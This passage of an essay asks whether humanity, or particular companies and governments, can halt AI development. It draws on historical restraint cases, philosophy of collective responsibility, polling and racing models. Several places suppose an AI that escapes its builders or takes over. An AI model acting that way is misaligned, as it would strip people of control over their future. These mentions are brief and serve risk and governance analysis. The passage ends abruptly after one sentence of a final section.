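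AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Such trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month, but companies and regulators did not use them in time. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the resulting losses at trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives.

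Six well-known cases show roughly what people gave up and what it took to stick to the decision. Germline editing, in the second row, means changing genes that a child will pass on.

| Case | Value given up | Who had to refrain | Ease of checking | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some months of research | A small community of biologists | Hard inside a laboratory, easier once they published | Less than a year, then guidelines that regulators later relaxed in part |
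| Human germline editing | Uncertain; little medical need so far, perhaps much more for enhancement | Any laboratory and clinic with the skills | Hard before a birth | Mostly still holds; one known breach, in China in 2018 |
| Biological weapons | Small for states with nuclear weapons | Every state | Very hard | The Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty from the start |
| Atmospheric nuclear tests | Small, since tests could move underground | Five states at first | Easy, because fallout travels | Since 1963 for three states; France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980 |
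| Supersonic airliners | Probably small; Concorde never recovered its development costs | A few governments and manufacturers | Easy | The US ended funding in 1971, but Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 |
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, by AI Impacts' estimate | Each country separately | Easy | Decades in countries such as Italy; France went ahead |

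In no row did everyone give up something of great value. Nuclear power was valuable, but the countries that gave it up did so individually while others kept building. When everyone had to refrain, they mostly gave up something of little use to them. Biologists in 1974 stopped only until they could agree on rules, so their case is a better precedent for pausing to work out precautions than for never building something.

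Geoengineering is closer to an exception. Korzekwa estimates that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that amount in costs, yet no country has done it on a scale that would matter. Opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments. But the benefits would be spread over the whole world, and the worst damage from warming is still to come, so no government has yet had to resist a very strong temptation. The norm against studying the subject also weakened quickly. After one influential climate scientist, Paul Crutzen, published on it in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years.

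The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how restraint can fail without anyone outside being able to prove it. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. Meanwhile it expanded its own programme, largely behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, until tens of thousands of people worked on it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992. The treaty forbids biological weapons under any label, so it is doubtful that the Soviet Union could have stayed within its letter by calling the work defence, as one reader suggested in the exchange over *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*. But the treaty does allow research for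 protective purposes, which makes cheating hard to recognise. When a technology is hard to check, an apparently clean record may only mean that nobody has defected or leaked anything yet.

### How far the record carries over to AI

AI has both military and commercial value, and companies can keep much of the commercial value. Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that the three cases studied show strong temptations is that it is unclear who would have profited. A vaccine company would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier, whereas Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI when Korzekwa wrote. A reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, comparing AI with nuclear power, similarly said that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Politicians who restrict AI therefore have to take away profits that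 already exist or are very near.

Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI in military value, and they offer mixed support for the claim that AI development can be controlled. Most states that considered building them did not, but the most powerful states built and kept them. The result was a small group of nuclear states with a strong interest in keeping others out. A similar outcome for AI would limit who builds it but leave the members of the group free to continue.

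Verfassungsblog's essay argues against pessimism, but it lists several things that made restraint easier in the past. Some projects needed many years of uncertain work with nothing to sell along the way, some belonged to a single institution that could cancel them, and others repelled the public. Maas finds these features weak or missing in AI.

The way researchers collect cases also affects what anyone can infer from them. AI Impacts brainstorms, asks around and reads to find technologies that people resisted, according to its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* page. Such a list can show that restraint happens but not how often, because it leaves out the technologies that people tried and failed to stop. Maas also sees a bias in the other direction. We probably forget many cases of restraint, because dangerous weapons that nobody built get much less attention than those that somebody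 did. We may also wrongly count some of the cases we remember as restraint. For example, Maas says electric cars lost out to petrol cars around 1900 because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but a sceptical reader thought the poor batteries of the time were a likelier cause.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives a fairer sample because it includes failures as well as successes. The American government could not stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s, decades of police work have not ended the drug trade, and the music industry's lawsuits did not end file sharing. The successes include bans on blinding laser weapons and on human cloning, for which there was little demand. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or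 when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, have strong reasons to want it, and answer to many different authorities.

Sandberg mentions the attempts to restrain aviation by international agreement only in a footnote, but they may be a better comparison than anything in the table. Aviation had commercial and military value, and people saw the danger early. In 1899 states meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. Several major powers declined to renew the ban in 1907, and within a decade they were bombing one another's cities. At Geneva in the early 1930s governments discussed abolishing bombers and placing civil aviation under international control, but agreed on neither. This is only one case, but the lists of successes leave out failures like it.

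By one of Sandberg's conditions, frontier AI is easier to restrict than encryption was, because training the most capable models takes large, visible data centres. The other two conditions are much less favourable, because many people want AI and no single authority decides for all its builders. Restraint may also have to be more complete than it was with nuclear power, which spread to some countries and not to others. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a country that builds fewer of them reduces the danger. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, such partial restraint would not be enough.

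## Who holds the control when "humanity" is said to

No single authority decides for all the builders of AI, yet people often say that "humanity" controls whether AI gets built, or controls its own fate. In *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, a 2019 talk about his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that humanity's future is "almost entirely within humanity's control". A critic can reply that such claims confuse the control that people each have over their own actions with the control that humanity has as a group.

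### Two readings of the claim

| | Distributive reading | Collective reading |
|---|---|---|
| What "humanity controls AI development" means | For every act that goes into building advanced AI, some person could decline to do it | People as a group can decide that nobody will build advanced AI, and can carry the decision out |
| Who can use the control | Each person, over his or her own acts | Whoever decides for the group |
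| Whether it is true | Plainly true, as long as people do the building | Disputed |

Inferring the collective reading from the distributive one is like arguing that because every child has a mother, one woman is the mother of every child.

Suppose a hundred people want to cross an old footbridge that can carry fifty. Each of them can choose to stay off, but that only reduces the crowd from 100 to 99, so no one person can control whether the bridge is overloaded.

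The crowd would have control if the bridge had a gate and a gatekeeper, or if people took a vote and enough of them were then willing to block the way. Without either, the bridge might still survive, because fifty people might notice the rotten planks and stay off, much as people everywhere refrain from eating sand in Grace's comparison. That would be a good outcome, but the crowd would not have controlled it, because if sixty people had thought the planks were sound, the other forty could not have stopped them from crossing.

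AI may be more like a bridge that collapses under one person, since a single reckless builder might be enough to cause a takeover. Suppose each of a hundred people independently has a 99 per cent chance of staying off the bridge. The chance that all of them stay off is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With only five people, it would be about 95 per cent. So a group of very reliable people can still be unreliable, and it becomes much less reliable as more people have to refrain.

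People who object to the conquest analogy could rely on the distributive reading alone. They would then have to claim that everyone who could help build advanced AI and recognises the danger will refuse. But this protects us only if practically everyone able to build it recognises the danger. Under collective control, it would be enough to convince the people who decide for the group.

### What a group needs before it can decide

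In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) draws on his work with Philip Pettit to explain when a group is an agent in its own right. An agent represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue them. Even a thermostat meets these conditions in a very simple way. Companies, courts and states also meet them, because they have procedures for forming a view and acting on it. A crowd of pedestrians whose movements accidentally cause a stampede does not meet them.

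List also offers a test of whether talk of group agents is more than a metaphor. If social scientists cannot explain what a group does without treating it as an agent, we have some reason to believe it is one. States and firms do well on this test. Game theorists explained much of the Cold War by treating the United States and the Soviet Union as players with beliefs and aims. But people who explain the development of AI talk about companies and governments, and it is hard to see what they would gain by adding humanity as another player. The United Nations General Assembly is perhaps the closest humanity has to a place where it could form a view, and the Assembly cannot forbid a company to train a model.

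The objectors could still be right. List distinguishes group agency from collective action, in which several parties cooperate without becoming a new agent. Governments could therefore stop AI development together even if humanity never became an agent. "Humanity" would then be shorthand for those governments, and the objectors would need to explain which governments would cooperate and why.

They would also need to say how the governments would decide. List describes a court of three judges in which a majority answers yes to each question that bears on a defendant's liability, although no judge thinks the defendant is liable. The same thing could happen with AI. Imagine three governments that each favour a halt only if the danger is serious, cheating is detectable and the cost is bearable:

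| | Serious danger? | Detectable cheating? | Bearable cost? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Government B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Government C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The three reject the halt unanimously if they vote on it directly, but adopt it if they vote on each question and then draw the conclusion. Their opinions are the same in both cases, so there is no fact about what they have decided as a group until they choose a procedure. The same is true of humanity, which has far more members and no agreed procedure.

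In *The Precipice*, Ord looks at humanity "as a group agent, comprising all of us over all time", in a passage that Anders Sandberg (2025) quotes in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. Ord (2020) grants in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* that "humanity is not a coherent agent", since people disagree and compete. He answers that this is true of all collective agents and does not stop us from talking about a company's interests or a country's priorities.

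This answer overlooks the boards and legislatures that settle what a company or country will do when its members disagree. The comparison is harmless for Ord's main purpose, which is to ask the ethical question of what we could accomplish if we acted together. But it becomes a problem when he adds that "we can pull back from the brink if we choose". The crowd at the footbridge could say the same, and the difficulty in both cases is making that choice as a group.

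Ord's best evidence is the eradication of smallpox, which no country could have achieved alone. It shows that governments with deep disagreements can set up and finish a joint effort. But hardly anyone stood to gain from the survival of smallpox, while many people stand to gain from AI.

Sandberg is more willing to take humanity's agency literally. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive structure with a high degree of coordination across time and space, and thinks it makes sense to credit ours with character and collective agency, though he concedes that it is debatable whether the world is coordinated enough to count yet. His discussion of markets is more useful here. Traders may produce prosperity without any of them aiming at it, and the market does not reflect on the result. AI development today looks more like this than like a plan, although individual companies do plan.

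### The same dispute about the climate

Scholars of climate change have already argued about whether "humanity" is the right name for those responsible. Some call the present age the Anthropocene, because human activity now shapes the whole planet, and tell its history as the rise of a species that learned to use fire. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg reply in *The geology of mankind?* (2014) that humankind in general did not create the fossil economy and does not uphold it. They consider talking about the species as a whole analytically flawed and "inimical to action".

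Both complaints apply to AI, the first more strongly. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, in very unequal amounts, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If we say that humanity is building AI, we attribute the decision to billions of people whom nobody consulted. We also make it harder to see what anyone should do about it, because we leave out the companies, which people can petition, sue or regulate.

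Still, the people who start something may not be able to stop it. A few British mill owners could choose steam over water power, but ending the use of fossil fuels now requires changes in nearly every country. Similarly, a few companies may bear most of the blame for a dangerous AI, but stopping them might not be enough because others could take their place.

The political theorist Manuel Arias Maldonado (2019), in *Humanity as a political subject in the Anthropocene*, sees "the absence of the collective subject" that is supposed to deal with planetary risks as a major obstacle. He asks where one could find the will to make structural changes, or anything resembling a global government. But he also thinks people have to start seeing humanity as an agent before they can build a global politics around it. If so, Ord's way of talking might help create the coordination it presupposes. It would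 then be a reasonable way to rally people, though still a poor description of who can stop AI today.

### Whether an unorganised group can organise itself

A better reply to the charge of equivocation is that a group that cannot yet decide anything may be able to turn itself into one that can, and may have a duty to do so. The philosopher Virginia Held explored this possibility in a 1970 article on whether a random collection of individuals can be morally responsible. In one of her cases, a few strangers in a subway car watch one passenger attack another and do nothing, though together they could stop it. Held thought we could hold the strangers responsible as a collection if any reasonable person could see what they should do.

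In another of Held's cases, a man lies trapped under a collapsed building while three passers-by disagree about how to free him, and he dies. We can blame them for failing to agree on a way of choosing a plan, though not for failing to carry out a particular one, since none was obvious. AI is more like this case than the attack. Many people think somebody should do something, but they disagree about how great the danger is and whether to stop, slow down or regulate.

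Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, raises a problem for Held's view that the responsibility falls on every member. In Schmid's version of the subway case, the attacker is too strong for any one passenger but not for two. You call the police and ask the others to help you, but they look away. The group, which includes you, has failed to act, but you have done nothing wrong. Joel Feinberg's taxonomy of collective responsibility, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, has a category for such fault, which belongs to a group but is not distributed among its members.

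An AI company that proposed a joint slowdown and got no answer might compare itself to the passenger who asked for help. The comparison would be only partly fair, because that passenger did not join the attack while waiting for a reply.

Schmid thinks a failure is "ours" only if we are aware of it together. The passengers in the subway car must not only each see the attack but attend to it jointly and know, as a group, that they should act. A glance may establish this among them, but eight billion people have no equivalent. So when objectors say that a society will recognise the danger, their argument requires people to be worried and to know that others are worried and ready to act.

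Stephanie Collins, who wrote *The Tripartite Model* (2019), is stricter than Held. According to Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Collins holds that a group can bear a duty only if its members share a decision-making procedure. On this view, saying that an unorganised group ought to do something should mean that each member has a duty to help coordinate. Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, places similar duties on people who are likely to contribute to structural injustice, and holds that they must take precautions now against contributing later. If the idea carries over to AI, the duty to organise falls mainly on those who build and finance it.

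These philosophers disagree about who has a duty, but the objection to the conquest analogy depends on whether people are able to organise. A duty to organise is no protection if the others refuse. The prospects depend on how many people have to join in. Eight billion people cannot organise themselves in time to respond to a particular dangerous model. But the heads of the leading AI companies and the responsible officials in Washington and Beijing would fit into one subway car and know how to reach one another, so they could plausibly organise themselves. They do not agree that anything is wrong, however, and some of them, unlike Held's bystanders, profit from carrying on.

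### Who can stop what

The people with some control over AI development have very different powers, and each power has a different limit:

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads and boards | Cancel a training run or withhold a model | Staff and investors may resist; rivals can continue |
| Investors | Withhold money for chips and data centres | Other investors may step in; a profitable company needs them less |
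| Key employees | Refuse the work or resign | Companies can replace them, and they may end up working for a rival |
| Chipmakers | Refuse or delay sales | They lose revenue; chips already sold keep working |
| US government | Forbid training in the United States; restrict chip exports | Courts, divided powers and elections; no authority over Chinese companies |
| Chinese government | Order companies in China to stop | No authority over American companies |
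| Voters in democracies | Replace the government | They vote rarely, on many issues at once, and only in their own country |

Formal authority can give less control than it appears to. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. The board was entitled to do this, but employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan points out that Microsoft had no formal control over the board but was OpenAI's main funder and supplier of computing power. He concludes that the episode was about profit and never about saving humanity.

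The motives are harder to establish than the balance of power. The employees and Microsoft defeated the board, so they evidently had more control over OpenAI than its legal structure suggested. That doesn't mean they could have stopped AI development. Employees who threaten to take their skills elsewhere are powerful because someone else wants to keep building AI. If they had resigned in protest against the technology, other companies could have continued and might have hired some of them.

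Chipmakers could more easily affect all the leading developers at once. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the chips that train frontier models. If either refused to supply the AI industry, it would affect nearly every company at the frontier. But both earn a great deal from the AI boom, so they would probably refuse only if governments made them. The United States has already used this power for a different purpose, by restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Such measures limit how fast a country can add computing power, but the country can keep using the chips it already has.

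The US and Chinese governments have the strongest powers on the list. As Shulman argued, each could prohibit its own companies from racing towards an AI that might overthrow it. China has shown that it can stop a powerful technology company at short notice. In November 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group, expected to be the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. If both governments wanted a halt, they could probably stop most frontier development for a time, and could use the chip supply to put pressure on other countries. This claim is much more specific than "humanity can stop" and easier to test.

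Most people do not appear in the table. A nurse in Lagos cannot vote in American elections, owns no shares in AI companies and does not work for any of their suppliers. She is part of the humanity said to control AI, but she has hardly more control over it than people in Mexico had over the decision to send ships from Cuba.

### What the public wants and who "we" are

American voters are among the members of the public best placed to influence AI, and most would like it to develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too fast, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. The survey's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

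The poll asked about the pace of AI development, so people who answered "too fast" did not necessarily want it to stop, and they could have had many reasons for wanting it slower. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press report on the poll, quotes a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is losing his job to self-driving lorries. But about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, so worries about control are common too.

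The respondents had no obvious way to turn these opinions into a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed one because China might gain an advantage, although slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of how he handles AI, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Voters who want slower development can remove politicians more easily than they can find any who will deliver it. Americans are also only about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even an American government that did exactly what its voters wanted would not be acting for humanity.

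In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, then asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) whether the industry should be the one to slow it. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that the commercial race makes the risks worse. But he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic.

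Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) focuses on a plan to give outside evaluators desks inside AI companies, which Amodei compared to having supervisors work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because a government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators would be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. They would also be tempted to seek jobs at the company they were checking, where entry-level pay can be around $400,000. Karpf's alternative is "the adversarial force of government regulation". He expects that companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay when their products hacked websites.

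This would move the decision to an institution that voters can at least influence. List draws a related proposal from the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the operating company, but nobody was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. List suggests that powerful organisations should get a licence to operate only if they can show they have procedures for making responsible decisions.

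Karpf's remedy suits harms small enough for a company to pay for. Fines work less well against an AI takeover, because there might be no court left to impose them, so a government that feared a takeover would have to intervene beforehand. Regulation also leaves the American government free to choose speed, roughly the position it took in September 2026.

Grace had raised a similar question about the word "we" in Time in 2023. People worried that if "we" did not sprint ahead, someone less responsible would, but she observed that "we" usually meant researchers in the West, or even those in one laboratory or company. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but it matters to researchers and investors who hope for fame or fortune. An argument that "we" have to race may therefore reflect their interests but not everyone else's. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on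 thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he trusts himself to do it more carefully than someone else would.

### What follows if no single actor can stop AI

Several companies or countries might be able to stop AI together even if none could stop it alone, just as four people can carry a piano downstairs when one can't. People who think AI is unstoppable often overlook this. They argue that no company can stop it, since its rivals would continue, and that no country can either, and they conclude that nobody can. The opposite mistake is to assume that because each of them could refuse to build it, they can all be made to refuse. Whether they can cooperate depends on what they want and how well they can check on one another.

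O'Sullivan suspects a motive behind the talk of inevitability. When technology leaders say that we can't stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, complain that people assume superintelligence is coming and treat it as a constraint on every other policy, when they should treat its arrival as an outcome that policy can promote or avoid. Both criticisms are useful against anyone who merely assumes inevitability, but they don't prove that a halt is feasible, because a claim of inevitability may be true even if it suits the people who make it.

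A halt is easier when few people have to agree to it, so the concentration of AI development in a few companies helps anyone who wants to stop it. The footbridge percentages are only illustrative, because real companies and governments do not decide independently. Concentration also makes the decision less likely to reflect what most people think. The executives who could agree on a halt without consulting the public can also carry on without consulting it, and their private stakes differ from other people's.

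Spreading control more widely would not make the result more democratic. If anyone could build advanced AI, a small minority could keep developing it even if the majority wanted to stop, and the 8 per cent of American adults who think AI is developing too slowly would be far more than enough. The majority could prevail only through an authority strong enough to restrain every developer and still answerable to the public.

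Such an authority would bring its own danger. Ord's list of catastrophes that would destroy humanity's potential includes "a world in chains", in which an oppressive regime controls the whole planet indefinitely. A body able to enforce a worldwide halt would have some of the powers such a regime needs, and the more it had to monitor, the more of those powers it would have. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres is a limited task, but if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere.

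## The case that competition removes the choice

No authority can restrain every AI developer today, so each company and government decides for itself whether to continue. Many people think competition forces developers to continue. Suppose the managers of an AI company become convinced that its next model could help bring about an AI takeover, and they stop work. The company loses customers, investors and eventually its best engineers. Rivals build a similar model a few months later, so the world is in as much danger as before. Managers at every company can foresee this, so they all continue, including those who fear the result.

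This argument claims that whoever stops alone loses, and that stopping alone prevents nothing. The second claim matters more to people who are really frightened, because someone might give up a fortune to save the world, but hardly anyone would do so if it made no difference.

Governments may reason the same way, much as Māori tribes did when their neighbours bought muskets. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

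### Racing whatever the rival does

People often present the argument as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B. The numbers show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
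| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. A promise from B to hold back would not help, because A would still do better by racing even if B kept it.

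The argument depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. If that payoff were only 2, this would be a trust game instead. The usual explanation for why a government that fears AI would still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint is that the danger comes from haste, and a country far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. A government that expected advanced AI to escape its builders however carefully they worked would have no reason to value racing alone at 4.

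Researchers often decide by assumption which game applies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the trust game. Slowing down for safety could reasonably count as either game.

Some competitors may not face a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players ran imaginary companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, says an unsafe step carried a company one and a half times as far as a safe one. Two unsafe players earned 2 points each per round and two safe players earned 1 each, so both would have preferred to race if nothing else had mattered. But unsafe steps also raised the chance that a company would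 lose everything at the end. Two companies that always play safe expect 59 points each, and two that always play unsafe expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the highest value that chance can reach. Both therefore do better by playing safe only if *p* exceeds about 13 per cent.

So competition has not taken any choice away from competitors who think the risk is small, because they are doing what they want. The argument applies only to those who would prefer mutual restraint. In the experiment, players' unsafe choices depended on the state of the race and not on the level of risk, which suggests that pressure from a rival can outweigh the danger. But the players were risking points, and a disaster ruined only the company that had cut corners.

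### Racing to the Precipice

In the table, each side either races or holds back, but real developers can also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, published in *AI & Society* 2016) models this choice.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking fewer precautions makes a team faster. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

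Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal:

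*s* = *µ* / (*en*), or complete safety if this is 1 or more

Two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 would each expect a payoff of 0.5 if both were completely safe. But either team could raise its payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to about 0.8 while the other stayed completely safe. The other team would then have a reason to cut further, and this would continue until both had a safety level of 0.5. The chance of disaster would then be 50 per cent, and each team would expect a payoff of only 0.25, but neither could raise its payoff by becoming more careful alone.

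The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1, which means that abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as being the most capable instead of the least:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

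Less enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more than risk-taking. More teams usually increase it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *µ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

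Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the teams in their model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. When everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, so a leader far enough ahead takes no risks. This makes a slowdown harder to negotiate, because rivals who inspect one another also learn how close the race is. But the researchers acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

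The model shows how competition could make AI dangerous even if every team wants to avoid a disaster. It does not show that competition forces anyone to build AI, because the teams have no option to stay out. If we add that option, the model only partly supports the claims about stopping alone. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, one team's departure does lower the risk, from 80 to 75 per cent. Whether the team that leaves loses by it depends on how much it minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, its expected payoff falls from 0.04 to 0. At an enmity of 0.5, its payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.25 because the remaining four teams become more careful, assuming that they notice its departure and that no newcomer takes its place.

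### Competition over generations

Allan Dafoe describes a slower mechanism, which doesn't require anyone to calculate payoffs. He developed it in a 2015 article on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than people's choices do, and restated it in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind.

Any group can ignore a new technology. But if another group gains a military or economic advantage by adopting it, the rest eventually have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, most surviving societies use the technology, whatever they originally wanted. Historians of technology used to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

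Many historians and sociologists reject this kind of explanation. When they study an invention closely, they find people with ideas and interests making decisions, not an impersonal force. Dafoe compares them to scientists who study how wind and stones make ripples in water. Those scientists would be right about the ripples but wrong to dismiss someone who had noticed that the tides follow the moon. A historian who studies a few years in one place will seldom see military selection at work, because wars are rare and people anticipate competition and adapt before it ruins them.

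Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose freedom to stay closed was "time limited" by how long Western powers would leave it alone. He overstates when he says that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, since domains and villages kept matchlocks throughout the period. But those guns could not match Perry's steamships. Another example is British electricity. Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until they became too expensive and it adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already set up a body to build the grid in 1926, so the change was at least partly due to peacetime costs.

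This mechanism partly supports the pessimists, because it suggests that a country's decision to do without AI would not last, even if its people were united and sincere. But Japan held out against selection for more than two centuries, and anyone who wants to slow AI would welcome a delay that long. Selection also requires competitors. The shogunate stopped the lords from competing for foreign guns, and Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times.

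The mechanism also works differently for a technology that displaces the society that adopts it. An AI that takes over gives its builders no lasting advantage, but competition could still lead them to build it because each earlier step benefits them. Dafoe allows for something similar when he places the environment above military and economic competition, since a civilisation can outcompete its neighbours and still prove unsustainable. When civilisations failed in this way in the past, people elsewhere survived and could do better, but an AI takeover might leave nobody able to.

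### Amodei's argument in January 2026

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives the clearest recent statement of the argument by someone who builds AI. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argues in four steps:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. Its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, or perhaps even once they had learned to control fire.
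2. If one company refuses to build it, others will do so almost as quickly.
3. If every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on.
4. AI has enormous economic and military value, and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt, so he sees no way to persuade those countries to stop.

The claim about the transistor concerns whether people will ever build powerful AI, but he calls slowing down untenable, and that is a decision about when to build it. Even if powerful AI was bound to come eventually, people might be able to delay it by ten years. The argument against slowing down therefore depends on the other three steps.

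Amodei proposes to manage the race between companies within democracies through a common legal framework. Anthropic, for example, runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models they account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. Amodei fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove such filters to save money, and says that no single company can solve this voluntarily. A law could, at least within one country. So his case against slowing down rests on competition from authoritarian states, above all China.

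Amodei leaves some room for choice here too. He says that if democracies refused to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, they could gain a lead of a few years and spend some of it on building AI more carefully. He calls this "a slight moderation", but he writes in the same essay that powerful AI could be only one or two years away. If so, spending even two years of that lead would at least double the wait, which many people would call a substantial slowdown. The obstacle would then be political. Amodei complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures because there is so much money to be made from AI.

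Amodei also makes an exception to the fourth step. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but thinks countries might agree on restraint over biological weapons because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". Dictatorships presumably do not want an AI to overthrow them either. Amodei could reply that dictators would first have to believe in the danger, and that an obedient AI would be very useful to them. That is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on what the Chinese leadership believes, which can change, as Amodei's own view had by September.

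### Facts and forecasts

The argument that competition removes the choice needs close rivals, a large prize for being first and the absence of a binding agreement.

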